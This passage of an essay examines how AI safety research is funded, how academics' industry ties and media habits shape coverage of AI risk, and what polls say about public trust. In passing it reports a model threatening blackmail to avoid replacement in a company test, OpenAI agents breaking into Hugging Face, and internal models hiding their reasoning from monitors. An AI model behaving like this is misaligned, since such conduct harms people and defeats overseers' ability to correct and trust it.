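The often-quoted 88% and 97% are therefore shares of 85 and 33 professors. Excluding professors whose ties were unknown probably makes both figures too high, because professors without ties were more likely to end up in that group. One grant on a website was enough to show a tie, but ruling one out took a full CV. The true share among AI professors could be anywhere from 56% to 93%. The published breakdown by university doesn't help, because the AI figures for Stanford and Berkeley repeat the ethics figures and the counts for the four universities don't add up to the total of 75.

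Research funding is a more serious tie than an old internship, but the study counted both, so Mohamed Abdalla, who had interned at Google, would have counted as having a tie. Where the funding was known, companies had directly funded 58% of the AI professors and 58% of those with an ethics paper. This suggests that companies were funding AI researchers in general, with no special interest in ethicists. The study had no category for safety research, and it put professors in the ethics group if they had published even one paper on AI's ethics or social effects since 2015.

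The study's name refers to Project Whitecoat, through which the tobacco company Philip Morris looked for European scientists who might testify against limits on second-hand smoke. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that the tobacco and technology industries both spent more on academia as public opinion turned against them and regulation became more likely, and that both cited the spending as proof of good intentions. In 1986, the tobacco industry's research council boasted of more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 papers, although most of its money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco.

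But we know the tobacco companies' motives from internal documents released in lawsuits, which show lawyers rejecting any proposal that acknowledged nicotine was addictive. Abdalla and Abdalla had no comparable documents from technology companies and do not claim to prove intent. They also concede that technology has done far more good than tobacco, that its harms are harder to demonstrate, and that much critical research is nearly impossible without company access. They chose the comparison partly because readers already find tobacco money repellent, which makes it persuasive but is not evidence about Google.

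Tobacco companies also differed from AI companies in denying that their product was dangerous. Several AI companies publicize the dangers of theirs and pay people to study them, and Anthropic has funded campaigns for binding safety rules. Such companies can still steer researchers toward the dangers they find convenient to discuss. Researchers can use the tobacco comparison to decide what to look for, but it is a poor way to predict what AI companies will do.

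### Ties left off a policy paper

Some company ties matter most when academics give policy advice. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published by 17 researchers in 2024, argued that lawmakers should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting far-reaching rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reported that five of the 17 had company affiliations that the earlier article did not list. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the other four had co-founded companies including Databricks, Together.ai and World Labs.

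A disclaimer added to the article in October 2024 acknowledged that several authors had affiliations besides their universities and described the article as their personal views, but it did not name the companies. These jobs were not secret, since a vice president of Meta is a public figure. But a legislator's aide is unlikely to look up 17 names before passing an article to the legislator.

The omission doesn't make the article's argument wrong. Casper and colleagues reported no such affiliation for twelve of the authors, and the article also called for incident reporting and monitoring, which some companies would rather avoid. Casper and colleagues were arguing against the article, so they had a reason to check its authors. They were less careful with a number that supported their case. They reprint the Grey Hoodie chart with a caption saying that "the large majority" of academic computer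 scientists have had company money or jobs, although the study confirmed this for under half the professors in four departments.

### Dependence on a few donors

Safety researchers who avoid company money often depend on foundations instead, especially Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient made the grant that launched CHAI. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for people seeking grants, lists about $566 million in donations for 2025, of which Coefficient gave $409 million. The next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, directed $60 million. Many of these figures are estimates, some money is counted twice, and $85 million of Coefficient's total came from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Even so, Coefficient is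 by far the largest funder.

A foundation can influence research in several of the same ways as a company. Coefficient supports work on catastrophic risks and usually finds its grantees itself instead of waiting for applications. A young researcher who wants to study biased hiring software can see that the large grants are for something else. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors gave hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade, which created a supply of people who went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. If donors choose people who already worry about extinction and pay for their training, some of the later agreement among experts results from that choice. The experts may still be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

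Academics sometimes help funders decide who gets grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, consults a panel of outside organizations about disputed grants. CHAI, a Berkeley center, is on the panel, so it gives nonbinding advice on who should get money in its own field.

Foundations may cause self-censorship too. In October 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund publicly withdrew its recommendation of a grant to the researcher John Wentworth, citing public statements it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The organization that runs its grant rounds also doesn't want to recommend funding for work likely to inflame public debate about AI. A donor is entitled to refuse money to someone whose statements it dislikes, but other researchers who want a grant next year will have noticed, and some may withhold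 opinions that are merely inconvenient.

In other ways, a foundation is a safer funder than an AI company. It has no unreleased models or user records to withhold, and research showing that a chatbot is dangerous doesn't normally cost it any sales.

That second advantage may weaken as more donors get rich from AI. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI and, by Manifund's estimate, expects to give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated the combined philanthropic assets of that foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient is a favorite of Anthropic executives and will probably be one of the two main channels for such money. Much of the wealth depended on the companies going public. Anthropic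 did so in November 2026, in what the Associated Press called the biggest IPO ever.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that if future grants come from shares in AI companies, a fall in share prices would cut the budget for investigating those companies. A more immediate problem is that an investigator's findings could reduce the wealth of the people who will decide on the next grant.

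Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor that the organization is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He argued that philanthropy has a natural role in building safeguards because governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. Coefficient said in October 2026 that by default it donates its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds. This practice doesn't cover the investments of its future donors.

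### The charge of a coordinated campaign

Opponents of AI regulation have used AI safety's reliance on a few donors to attack it politically. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture and has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk from AI, including university labs. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a few donors, such as Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She calls the movement top-down rather than grassroots.

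Weiss-Blatt's estimates of the money have grown quickly. Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year's alarm about AI, put the total at half a billion dollars since 2014. The estimate was more than $1 billion by November 2025, and Weiss-Blatt raised it to $2.879 billion in an October 2026 article. The latest figure combines past grants with projections, so it is not what donors have already spent. Including projections can greatly increase a total. The funders in Manifund's guide gave about $566 million in 2025 but expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, including $1 billion that Coefficient had set aside for all catastrophic risks, not just those from AI.

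A large funding total isn't evidence of a large publicity campaign. Redwood's grant, for example, was for technical work on controlling AI systems and on models that fake good behavior. The $2.879 billion total was spread over many years and hundreds of organizations, and it is about a sixth of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026.

Weiss-Blatt is right that the money is concentrated, as the funders' own records confirm, but Sacks's claim that it created public distrust is much weaker. His evidence was a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in so many ways that the gap is almost no evidence about the effect of American foundations. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, the movement to which many of the donors belong, told Roytburg that most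 people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the donors' main concern. If donors had shaped public opinion, one would expect extinction to rank high among people's fears, but polls put it near the bottom.

Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it valued technological progress and supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks, which it said leaders in both parties recognized. Some safety groups were blunter, calling similar accusations by Sacks and Jason Kwon of OpenAI an attempt to intimidate critics, according to *Silicon Valley scares AI security advocates*, a reworded copy of a TechCrunch story.

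Intimidation may well be part of it, but academics can't dismiss every question about donors on those grounds. Google once cast doubt on a nonprofit's research into Google's influence over academics because Oracle, a Google rival, had funded the nonprofit. Safety researchers who object to company funding of other people's research will have to accept similar questions about Coefficient.

Hundreds of groups with similar funders and vocabulary may agree without ever having coordinated. Academics should worry more that the field could be wrong about something important and have few people paid to notice. Campos and Schiff, in *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, name a lack of feedback loops as one of the sector's problems. A foundation that pays for malaria nets can count deaths, but one that pays to prevent an AI catastrophe may not find out for decades whether its grants helped.

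### What a research group can do

A loss of independence rarely shows in a single paper. A group may be losing its independence if it publishes nothing unwelcome to its main funder for years, or if it drops a project soon after the funder sees early results. Often the public first suspects a problem when an opponent discovers a tie that the group never mentioned.

Disclosure protects against that kind of discovery and takes little effort. The Abdallas could not classify 119 of the 267 professors they studied because too little information was public, and they want every researcher to post a complete funding history. A useful list would include foundation grants, consulting, shares and free access to models as well as company grants. Disclosure will also help hostile readers. Weiss-Blatt's early totals came from public data, much of it on the donors' own websites, so the most open funders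 were the easiest to criticize. Disclosure does not remove the funder's influence either, so some ethicists would rather end funding relationships than disclose them.

Mixed funding reduces the damage that any one funder can do by leaving, provided the funders are separate. Moskovitz backs Coefficient, supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 grant round and helped fund a new grant program, Lightcone Commons. A professor with grants from all three may think the group's funding is diverse when much of it comes from one person. Public money is more clearly separate. AI Forge, a program of the National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, offers American universities about $1.5 million for a year's work on subjects such as AI control. But some public programs also include company money. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers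 of the UK AI Security Institute's £27 million Alignment Project.

Mixed funding takes time, because every funder has its own forms, deadlines and reports, and the National Science Foundation turns down most proposals. Keeping industry's share below half doesn't guarantee independence either. About a third of the funding for Toronto's Vector Institute, an AI research center, came from industry, and Abdalla and Abdalla thought it unreasonable to assume that the risk of losing that money had no effect on what the institute did in public.

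Publication rights matter most when a company supplies the data or the model. A good contract lets the research group publish whatever it finds and gives the company a fixed period to comment, but no veto. It also prevents the company from ending the project after seeing the results. A company may respond by offering less access or choosing a less demanding group, and a junior researcher may lose months to the negotiations.

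Researchers who are free to publish their results can still miss a harm if their data doesn't cover it. In a collaboration between Meta and the nonprofit Center for Open Science, four research teams will get data on teenage users but are not allowed to ask which posts those teenagers saw. They could therefore miss a pattern like the one Meta's own research found, where material close to eating-disorder content made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for others. Bak-Coleman and colleagues therefore advise academics to check before signing whether the data terms rule out the harms they want to study.

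Refusing company money is the easiest protection to explain to the public. The Astralis Foundation, which funds AI safety work in Europe and Asia, accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. It can do without their money because it has more than a dozen other donors. A university group that does the same may lose the computing power or model access its research needs, and companies can give both to someone less critical. Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't recommend completely separating academics from companies, partly because collaboration can give academics data they could not get otherwise.

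A group can also refuse company money for only some kinds of research. Abdalla and Abdalla would allow company funding for technical problems but require anyone who claims to study the technology's effects on society to be financially independent. Safety research often fits both categories. For example, measuring how often a chatbot deceives its users is a technical problem, but the answer could cost the company that built it a lot of money.

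## Getting quoted in the news

A researcher can do good work with clean funding and still be unknown to the public. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a Reuters Institute study of which academics reporters turn to, found that more than half of the 300 most cited AI academics in Britain and the United States had never appeared in major news outlets' coverage of AI by September 2019. All 300 were leaders in their fields, so weak research probably doesn't explain their absence.

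In September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic after four months and got more than 100 million views for a warning that famous professors had been giving for years.

### How reporters choose sources

A news story needs a peg, which is journalists' term for a reason to run it today instead of next month. A product launch is a convenient peg because the company sets the date, demonstrates something new and supplies an executive to explain it. A paper showing that chatbots deceive their users will still be true next week, so an editor can easily put it off.

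The reporter may then have only a few hours to find someone to quote. Generalists with little scientific training write more and more of the news about science and technology, and they depend heavily on institutions to tell them who the experts are. Companies make experts easy to find. One British technology journalist told the Reuters Institute of receiving at least one email mentioning AI every day. Some of the journalists the institute interviewed strongly denied writing stories from press releases, but others said they did so regularly. University press offices send releases too, though many cannot match the companies' efforts.

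An expert who gives one good quotation will probably get more calls from journalists, because finding someone new takes time and the new person may be dull or hard to follow. One journalist admitted that broadcasters stay with a fluent speaker "for maybe too long". A tabloid reporter described reworking quotations from other outlets' articles, so an academic can appear in several stories after a single interview.

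The coverage also comes from a fairly small group of reporters. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites an earlier study of 3,098 articles from four American and British outlets, more than 200 of them written by one journalist, Cade Metz. An academic whom a reporter like Metz trusts may get more coverage than one who sends press releases to a hundred newsrooms.

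Reporters without such contacts can use services that pass their questions to experts. Waugh (2026) reports in *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content* that AI-written publicity material was flooding one of these services by July 2026, and that three more widely published experts promoted by PR firms appeared not to exist. Professors have an advantage because their universities list them as staff, but this only helps with reporters who check.

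### Three counts of who gets quoted

Brennen, Nielsen and Philip Howard examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets for *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), the first of three studies that counted sources. Industry supplied 33% of the sources and universities 17%. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. This probably explains much of the difference, since a reporter covering a new product has to call the company but doesn't have to call a professor.

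Nielsen writes in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that researchers in Canada found much the same. Nielsen also cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage of AI was largely positive and treated it mainly as an economic subject.

The 2019 Reuters Institute study covered only academics. The researchers used Google Scholar profiles to identify the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States, then searched 34 British and 80 American news outlets for their names. The 16% who had an industry affiliation accounted for 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the citations.

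In the most recent of the three, *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) analyzed a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. The remaining 33% included people from universities, governments and nonprofits. Barakat also noticed that the newspaper called people from companies "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert", and that it often presented academics as skeptics regardless of what they had said.

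The two samples come from different countries and different kinds of outlet, so they don't show that industry's share doubled from 33% to 67% in six years. Barakat doesn't give the number of articles, and the results of a three-month sample depend a lot on what the companies were doing at the time. The 67% also doesn't separate executives quoted as experts from those who were the subject of the story. A reporter who quotes OpenAI's chief executive in an article about OpenAI isn't choosing an executive over a professor.

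Nobody appears to have published a similar count for 2025 or 2026. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers news from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024, but it measures which risks the articles discussed, not whom they quoted. The older figures may no longer hold, because the coverage has changed. In 5,846 articles from 18 popular news sites, Ryazanov and colleagues found that attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after ChatGPT's launch. The articles also focused more on danger, experts and political leaders.

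North American reporters may now be quite receptive to warnings. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American coverage of AI is unusually cautionary, although much of the difference disappears after adjusting for the generally negative tone of the region's news. That should help anyone with a warning, whether they work for a university or a company.

### Do company jobs bring fame?

In the Reuters Institute's 2019 figures, affiliated scholars made up 16% of all scholars but received 64.8% of the mentions. The other 84% received 35.2%. The average affiliated scholar therefore received about ten times as many mentions as the average unaffiliated one.

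The study's statistical model gives much higher figures, especially for Britain.

| Country | Scholars with an industry affiliation | Their share of mentions | Mentions per head, compared with other scholars | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 20 of 150 | 56.6% | 8.5 times | 34.6 times |
| US | 29 of 150 | 71.9% | 10.7 times | 20.6 times |

Dividing mentions by people gives the average coverage each group actually received. The model instead estimates how much more coverage an affiliated scholar would get than an unaffiliated one with the same citations, field, career length and gender. For example, a philosopher who has no company job and is constantly in the news raises the average for unaffiliated scholars, but the model may attribute the extra mentions to the philosopher's field.

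The Reuters Institute warned that the model's estimates were very uncertain. Only 20 of the British scholars had an affiliation, and ten people accounted for 76.9% of all British mentions, so one or two individuals could greatly change the result. The ten-to-one ratio is the safer figure to quote.

Neither figure shows that taking a company job gets a professor into the news, because the companies may have hired professors who were already famous. Companies recruit prominent academics, and one British journalist complained that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind". Some companies let academics keep their university jobs.

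This is hard to rule out because the researchers gave each scholar a single total for mentions from September 1980 to September 2019. If a professor spent ten years in the news and then joined Google, the earlier mentions would count as coverage of an affiliated scholar. A better study would compare the change in professors' coverage after they joined a company with the change for similar professors who stayed at their universities.

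An academic who refuses a company's job offer may give up a lot of attention if company press offices make researchers famous, but not much if companies mostly hire people who are already famous. Both are probably true to some extent.

Publishing more highly cited papers doesn't seem to be another way to get into the news. The model showed no relationship between citations and mentions. The ten most cited British scholars had 27.4% of their group's citations but only 7.5% of its mentions, and the ten most cited American scholars had 20.2% of the citations and 3.6% of the mentions in theirs.

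### The famous few

Only 12 of the 300 academics had more than 30 mentions each, and those 12 received 64.1% of all mentions. Nine of them had strong industry ties. The other three show that an academic can become well known without such ties, though few do. Two of the 12 were philosophers, so reporters evidently don't turn only to computer scientists.

The two academics best known for warning about AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, were not in the sample because they worked in Canada. Hinton was one of the three Toronto researchers whose start-up Google bought. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. He has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

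Hinton's fame is therefore only partly academic. His 2023 warning made news because a founder of the field was leaving one of its richest companies. Bengio, who stayed at the University of Montreal, began giving similar warnings at about the same time but had no company job to leave. He is among the most cited living scientists, but the 2019 study suggests that citations alone would not have got him into the news.

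This kind of fame lasts much longer than a viral post. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that Hinton's departure remained a reference point for years, even though the immediate reaction was smaller than the one in September 2026. A reporter writing about AI risk on an ordinary day can call Hinton or Bengio, and readers may recognize the name, which is a kind of influence that social media view counts don't measure.

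But a reporter who wants Hinton's opinion may not accept a postdoctoral researcher's instead, even if the postdoc ran the experiment. When reporters rely on two or three people, the public hears those people's personal estimates of the risk of catastrophe more often than it hears about anyone's results. Well-known professors can help by referring some reporters to the people who did the work.

### Channels that companies own or buy

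Companies can reach the public without going through reporters. Google DeepMind has had its own podcast since 2019, hosted by Hannah Fry, a mathematician and university professor. OpenAI bought its first Super Bowl advertisement in February 2025. Technology investors also have popular shows, such as the podcast All-In, which has ties to the White House.

Much of the news about AI now breaks on X, where researchers and executives often argue about it before other media cover it, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026). Academics can post there as freely as anyone else, but X's owner also runs a company that builds AI models.

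Industry-funded political groups also buy advertising. The nonprofit arm of an AI industry super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, ran 30-second advertisements aimed at policymakers. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* describes the advertisements as calling for standards that would protect children, jobs and intellectual property while letting American companies win. A viewer might easily think a group that wanted strict regulation had made them.

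Paid influencers are harder to recognize. More than 80 influencers on X were probably paid to promote articles about AI, according to Model Republic's November 2026 investigation, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* The investigator, Philip Dowdell, found that the links in their posts passed through a tracking address apparently used only by Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays people for the clicks they generate. He identified at least two dozen campaigns about AI, and only three of the articles they promoted took a cautious or pro-safety position.

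Most of the posts did not mention payment. One post that did mention it named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Some of the articles also looked like paid material. Four of the five from the website Trending Politics were labeled "sponsored" there.

Dowdell inferred the payments from the links and the firm's standard terms, not from invoices, and Urban Legend declined to comment. Several campaigns would have benefited the chipmaker Nvidia, but that doesn't show Nvidia paid for them. Many of the promoted articles attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", so this was not a case of AI companies against their critics.

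Some interview requests come from fake reporters. In April 2026, a "Michael Chen" at a news site called The Wire by Acutus asked an advocate at the nonprofit Encode for comment. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* concluded that Chen was a bot and that AI had generated the site, which carried articles attacking the AI industry's critics. It also reported signs that a pro-industry super PAC was paying for the site. Academics who get an interview request from an unfamiliar outlet should check that the reporter is real.

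Publicity for a company's own safety findings is different because the findings can be both true and embarrassing. In May 2025, on the day it released its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic published a safety report describing a test in which the model threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. News organizations around the world covered it. Reporters were already writing about the model that day, and a university group without early access could not have matched the timing.

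Publishing such results is better for the public than hiding them. But as a result, much of what people hear about dangerous AI behavior comes from tests that companies designed, ran and chose to announce. Publishing them also lets a company appear as both the source of the danger and the leading authority on it.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He added that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

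Coxon was not a senior figure. He joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on its GPT-4o model and moved to Anthropic in 2026. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), but he still had equity in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would do in future. Axios called him a whistleblower, although he revealed no specific wrongdoing.

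Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day and 173 million by 25 September. Lichtenberg compared it with posts about two earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, in which he complained that products had taken priority over safety, got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, in which he warned that "the world is in peril", got about 1 million in 48 hours.

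X counts a view each time it displays a post, so one person can add several views, and some people will have scrolled past without reading. Even so, a hundredfold difference between two Anthropic resignations in the same year is too big to dismiss as an effect of how X counts views.

Press coverage helped the post spread. Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, as Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* noted, and interviews followed. The Associated Press covered the resignation the next day, and PBS brought the story to a wider audience as *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

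Coxon's former colleagues kept the story in the news for a second day. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Another Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Within about two days, Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". A former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

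Lichtenberg attributes the reaction mainly to timing. When Hinton left Google in 2023, most people still found AI astonishing, and data centers were not a political issue. Public opinion turned against data centers in February and March 2026. By September, 77% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll were worried that data centers would raise electricity rates. Many readers were therefore already angry with the industry when Coxon accused it of recklessness.

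Lichtenberg also considers a less flattering explanation, the "availability cascade" that Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. A cascade can start almost arbitrarily, such as when a well-known account shares a post at the right moment. It can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence that he is right or wrong.

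Timing and luck could both have contributed to Coxon's success, and one case can't separate them. Sharma resigned just as opinion on data centers was turning, which makes it hard to explain the success by timing alone. An academic who tried to copy Coxon would be copying something that the people closest to it don't fully understand.

### The backlash

Critics of AI safety responded within days. They called the people giving warnings "doomers", linked them to effective altruism and the political left, and said wealthy donors were funding the warnings, a charge David Sacks had made a year earlier. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X, identified dozens of accounts promoting the criticism, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. All nine predated Coxon's resignation, and each became much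 more common right after it.

Many of the accounts had ties to the White House, to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz or to political groups that the AI industry supports. Johnston concluded that people close to the industry had produced and amplified much of the backlash, and that their accusation of a well-funded influence campaign applied to them as much as to their targets.

The analysis supports a narrower conclusion, that many of the loudest critics on X had links to the industry. Johnston chose accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so the results can't be used to estimate what proportion of all critics had such links. Some frequent posters had no links that Johnston knew of, and a few on the left dismissed the safety warnings as industry hype. A simultaneous rise in posts doesn't prove coordination either, because everyone was reacting to the same news. Anthropic's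 chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also just published an essay calling for slower development, which Johnston thinks prompted some of the attacks on METR.

Johnston also takes a side in the argument, because Model Republic is a project of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns against AI companies' misconduct. Johnston acknowledged that well-funded groups are trying hard to publicize AI risk. The data come only from X, so they don't show how many people outside it saw the attacks.

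Academics should expect this kind of criticism even if they had nothing to do with the event that prompted it. Two weeks after the resignation, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared AI safety researchers to the experts who had advised social media companies on disinformation, and called them a "partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts". It criticized METR for its chief executive's views on open borders and for working with RAND, a research organization that gets more than half its funding from the federal government. Neither point affects whether METR's measurements are right. A professor with a federal grant and a history of political posts could be attacked in the same way.

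### Why insiders get more attention than professors

A resignation from an AI company makes news in a way that a professor's long-held belief that AI is dangerous does not, because it happens on a particular day, requires a personal sacrifice, and sets an employee against an employer. Employees who give up shares when they leave also counter the suspicion that people at AI companies exaggerate the dangers to make their products seem powerful. Professors have less to give up, so they have no equally dramatic way to show that they are sincere.

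Insiders have also seen models that outsiders can't use. Coxon told Axios that models' awareness of being tested was now "just a daily fact" of working with them. Academics can usually study that behavior only in released models, though they often do so with more care than a post on X allows.

None of this guarantees attention, as Sharma's one million views show. Comparing the most successful resignation with the average professor's post would also exaggerate the insiders' advantage, since many employees leave AI companies with little public notice. A fairer comparison would be between employees and professors with similar followings who gave similar warnings in the same week.

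Company insiders can make the news even without being named. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen unnamed sources told Mills that both companies had models far stronger than their public ones, and that these had proved difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. They said some models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. The sources disagreed about whether researchers could solve the problem, and some thought the companies should stop training new models.

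OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In the replies Mills reported, neither company denied that employees were worried.

Two dozen sources are a small part of two large workforces, though they are a lot for a news story. Worried employees also have more reason to call a reporter than contented ones. "Many" could mean fifty people or a thousand. Readers can't judge how close any source was to the tests, and professors without access to the models can't check what the sources said.

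### What academics can offer reporters

Academics can still get quoted about events they didn't create. Model launches, hearings and resignations send reporters looking for someone who can explain the subject and doesn't work for the company involved. A group that has already written a one-page summary of its relevant findings and can return a call within the hour has a good chance of getting into the story. When Coxon wrote about extinction by the end of the decade, for instance, an academic could have explained which parts of the claim had experimental support and which were personal estimates.

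Talking to reporters takes time away from research. Reporters on deadline also ask about whatever is in the news, so a specialist in testing chatbots may end up commenting on chip exports. Researchers who decline questions outside their field lose some coverage, but they avoid mistakes that critics would save and repost.

Professors with company ties should disclose them before the interview, since few reporters will have time to check. Academics without such ties can mention that too. If most experts in the news have a link to industry, independence should appeal to reporters, though none of the three counts tested whether reporters look for it.

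A research group can get a lot of coverage and still be failing if its members only comment on company announcements. It could count stories about its own findings separately from stories in which it reacts to someone else's. If only the second count is growing, companies and their former employees are still deciding what the news is about.

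## Winning public trust and changing opinion

A professor on the news influences viewers only if they believe what they hear and change their minds because of it. Academics seem to have an advantage, since Americans trust scientists more than they trust the people who run AI companies. There is much less evidence that this trust helps academics persuade anyone.

### Whom people trust on AI

In May 2026, the polling firm Morning Consult asked 1,501 American adults whom they trusted to make decisions about AI. Independent scientists came first, with 54% of respondents trusting them "a lot" or "some" (Washington AI Network, *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide*, 2026). The equivalent figure was 47% for the general public, 41% for state governments and 36% for Congress. Only 13% trusted the chief executives of AI companies "a lot", and 34% trusted them "not at all". The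 network presented the poll at a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, so it had no obvious reason to make executives look bad.

The 54% for scientists combines two answers, only one of which is counted in the 13% for chief executives, so the figures don't show that Americans trust scientists four times as much. The network didn't publish the share who trusted chief executives "some", and it gives the full tables only to journalists. Since 34% answered "not at all", the combined figure for chief executives could in principle be anything from 13% to 66%.

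The closest match for the missing Morning Consult figure is in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published in September. It found that 24% of respondents trusted the leaders of AI companies either "a lot" (3%) or "some" (21%). Scientists would lead that figure by about two to one. But Quinnipiac asked about trust in general, not trust to make decisions, and its respondents were much less willing to answer "a lot" than Morning Consult's were. Morning Consult's figure is therefore probably higher than 24%, and the scientists' lead smaller.

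The order, at least, seems fairly reliable. The Future of Life Institute (2025), the advocacy group behind the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, asked Americans who should determine the development of the most advanced AI. Scientific organizations and government regulators ranked in the top three places, and technology companies came fourth.

Both polls asked about scientists who were independent or belonged to scientific organizations, so the results may not apply to professors with company ties. People may also respect scientists' findings without wanting scientists to make decisions. In Verasight's *How much trust people place in science and scientists* (2026), a poll from the same month as Morning Consult's, 68% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that they trusted science and scientists in general.

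People who use AI heavily are more inclined to trust AI companies. When Morning Consult asked whose judgment on AI regulation people trusted more, 34% chose their member of Congress, 26% chose the chief executive of an AI company and 40% weren't sure. Among the 18% who used AI several times a day, 44% chose the chief executive and 34% chose their member of Congress. These heavy users were as likely as everyone else to choose Congress, but they were far less likely to be unsure and about twice as likely to choose the chief executive. Only about 270 people were in this group, so chance could nearly account for the chief executives' ten-point lead, but not for the difference between heavy users and everyone else.

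Washington AI Network did not report a version of this question that included a scientist, so heavy users may still prefer a professor to a chief executive. It is also unclear from the figures whether using AI makes people trust the companies, because people who already trusted them may have adopted their products sooner.

A University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025 fits less well with the idea that the public trusts scientists over companies. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reported that 52% supported industry funding of AI research, while 46.5% supported federal funding. Fewer people also opposed industry funding (24%) than federal funding (32%).

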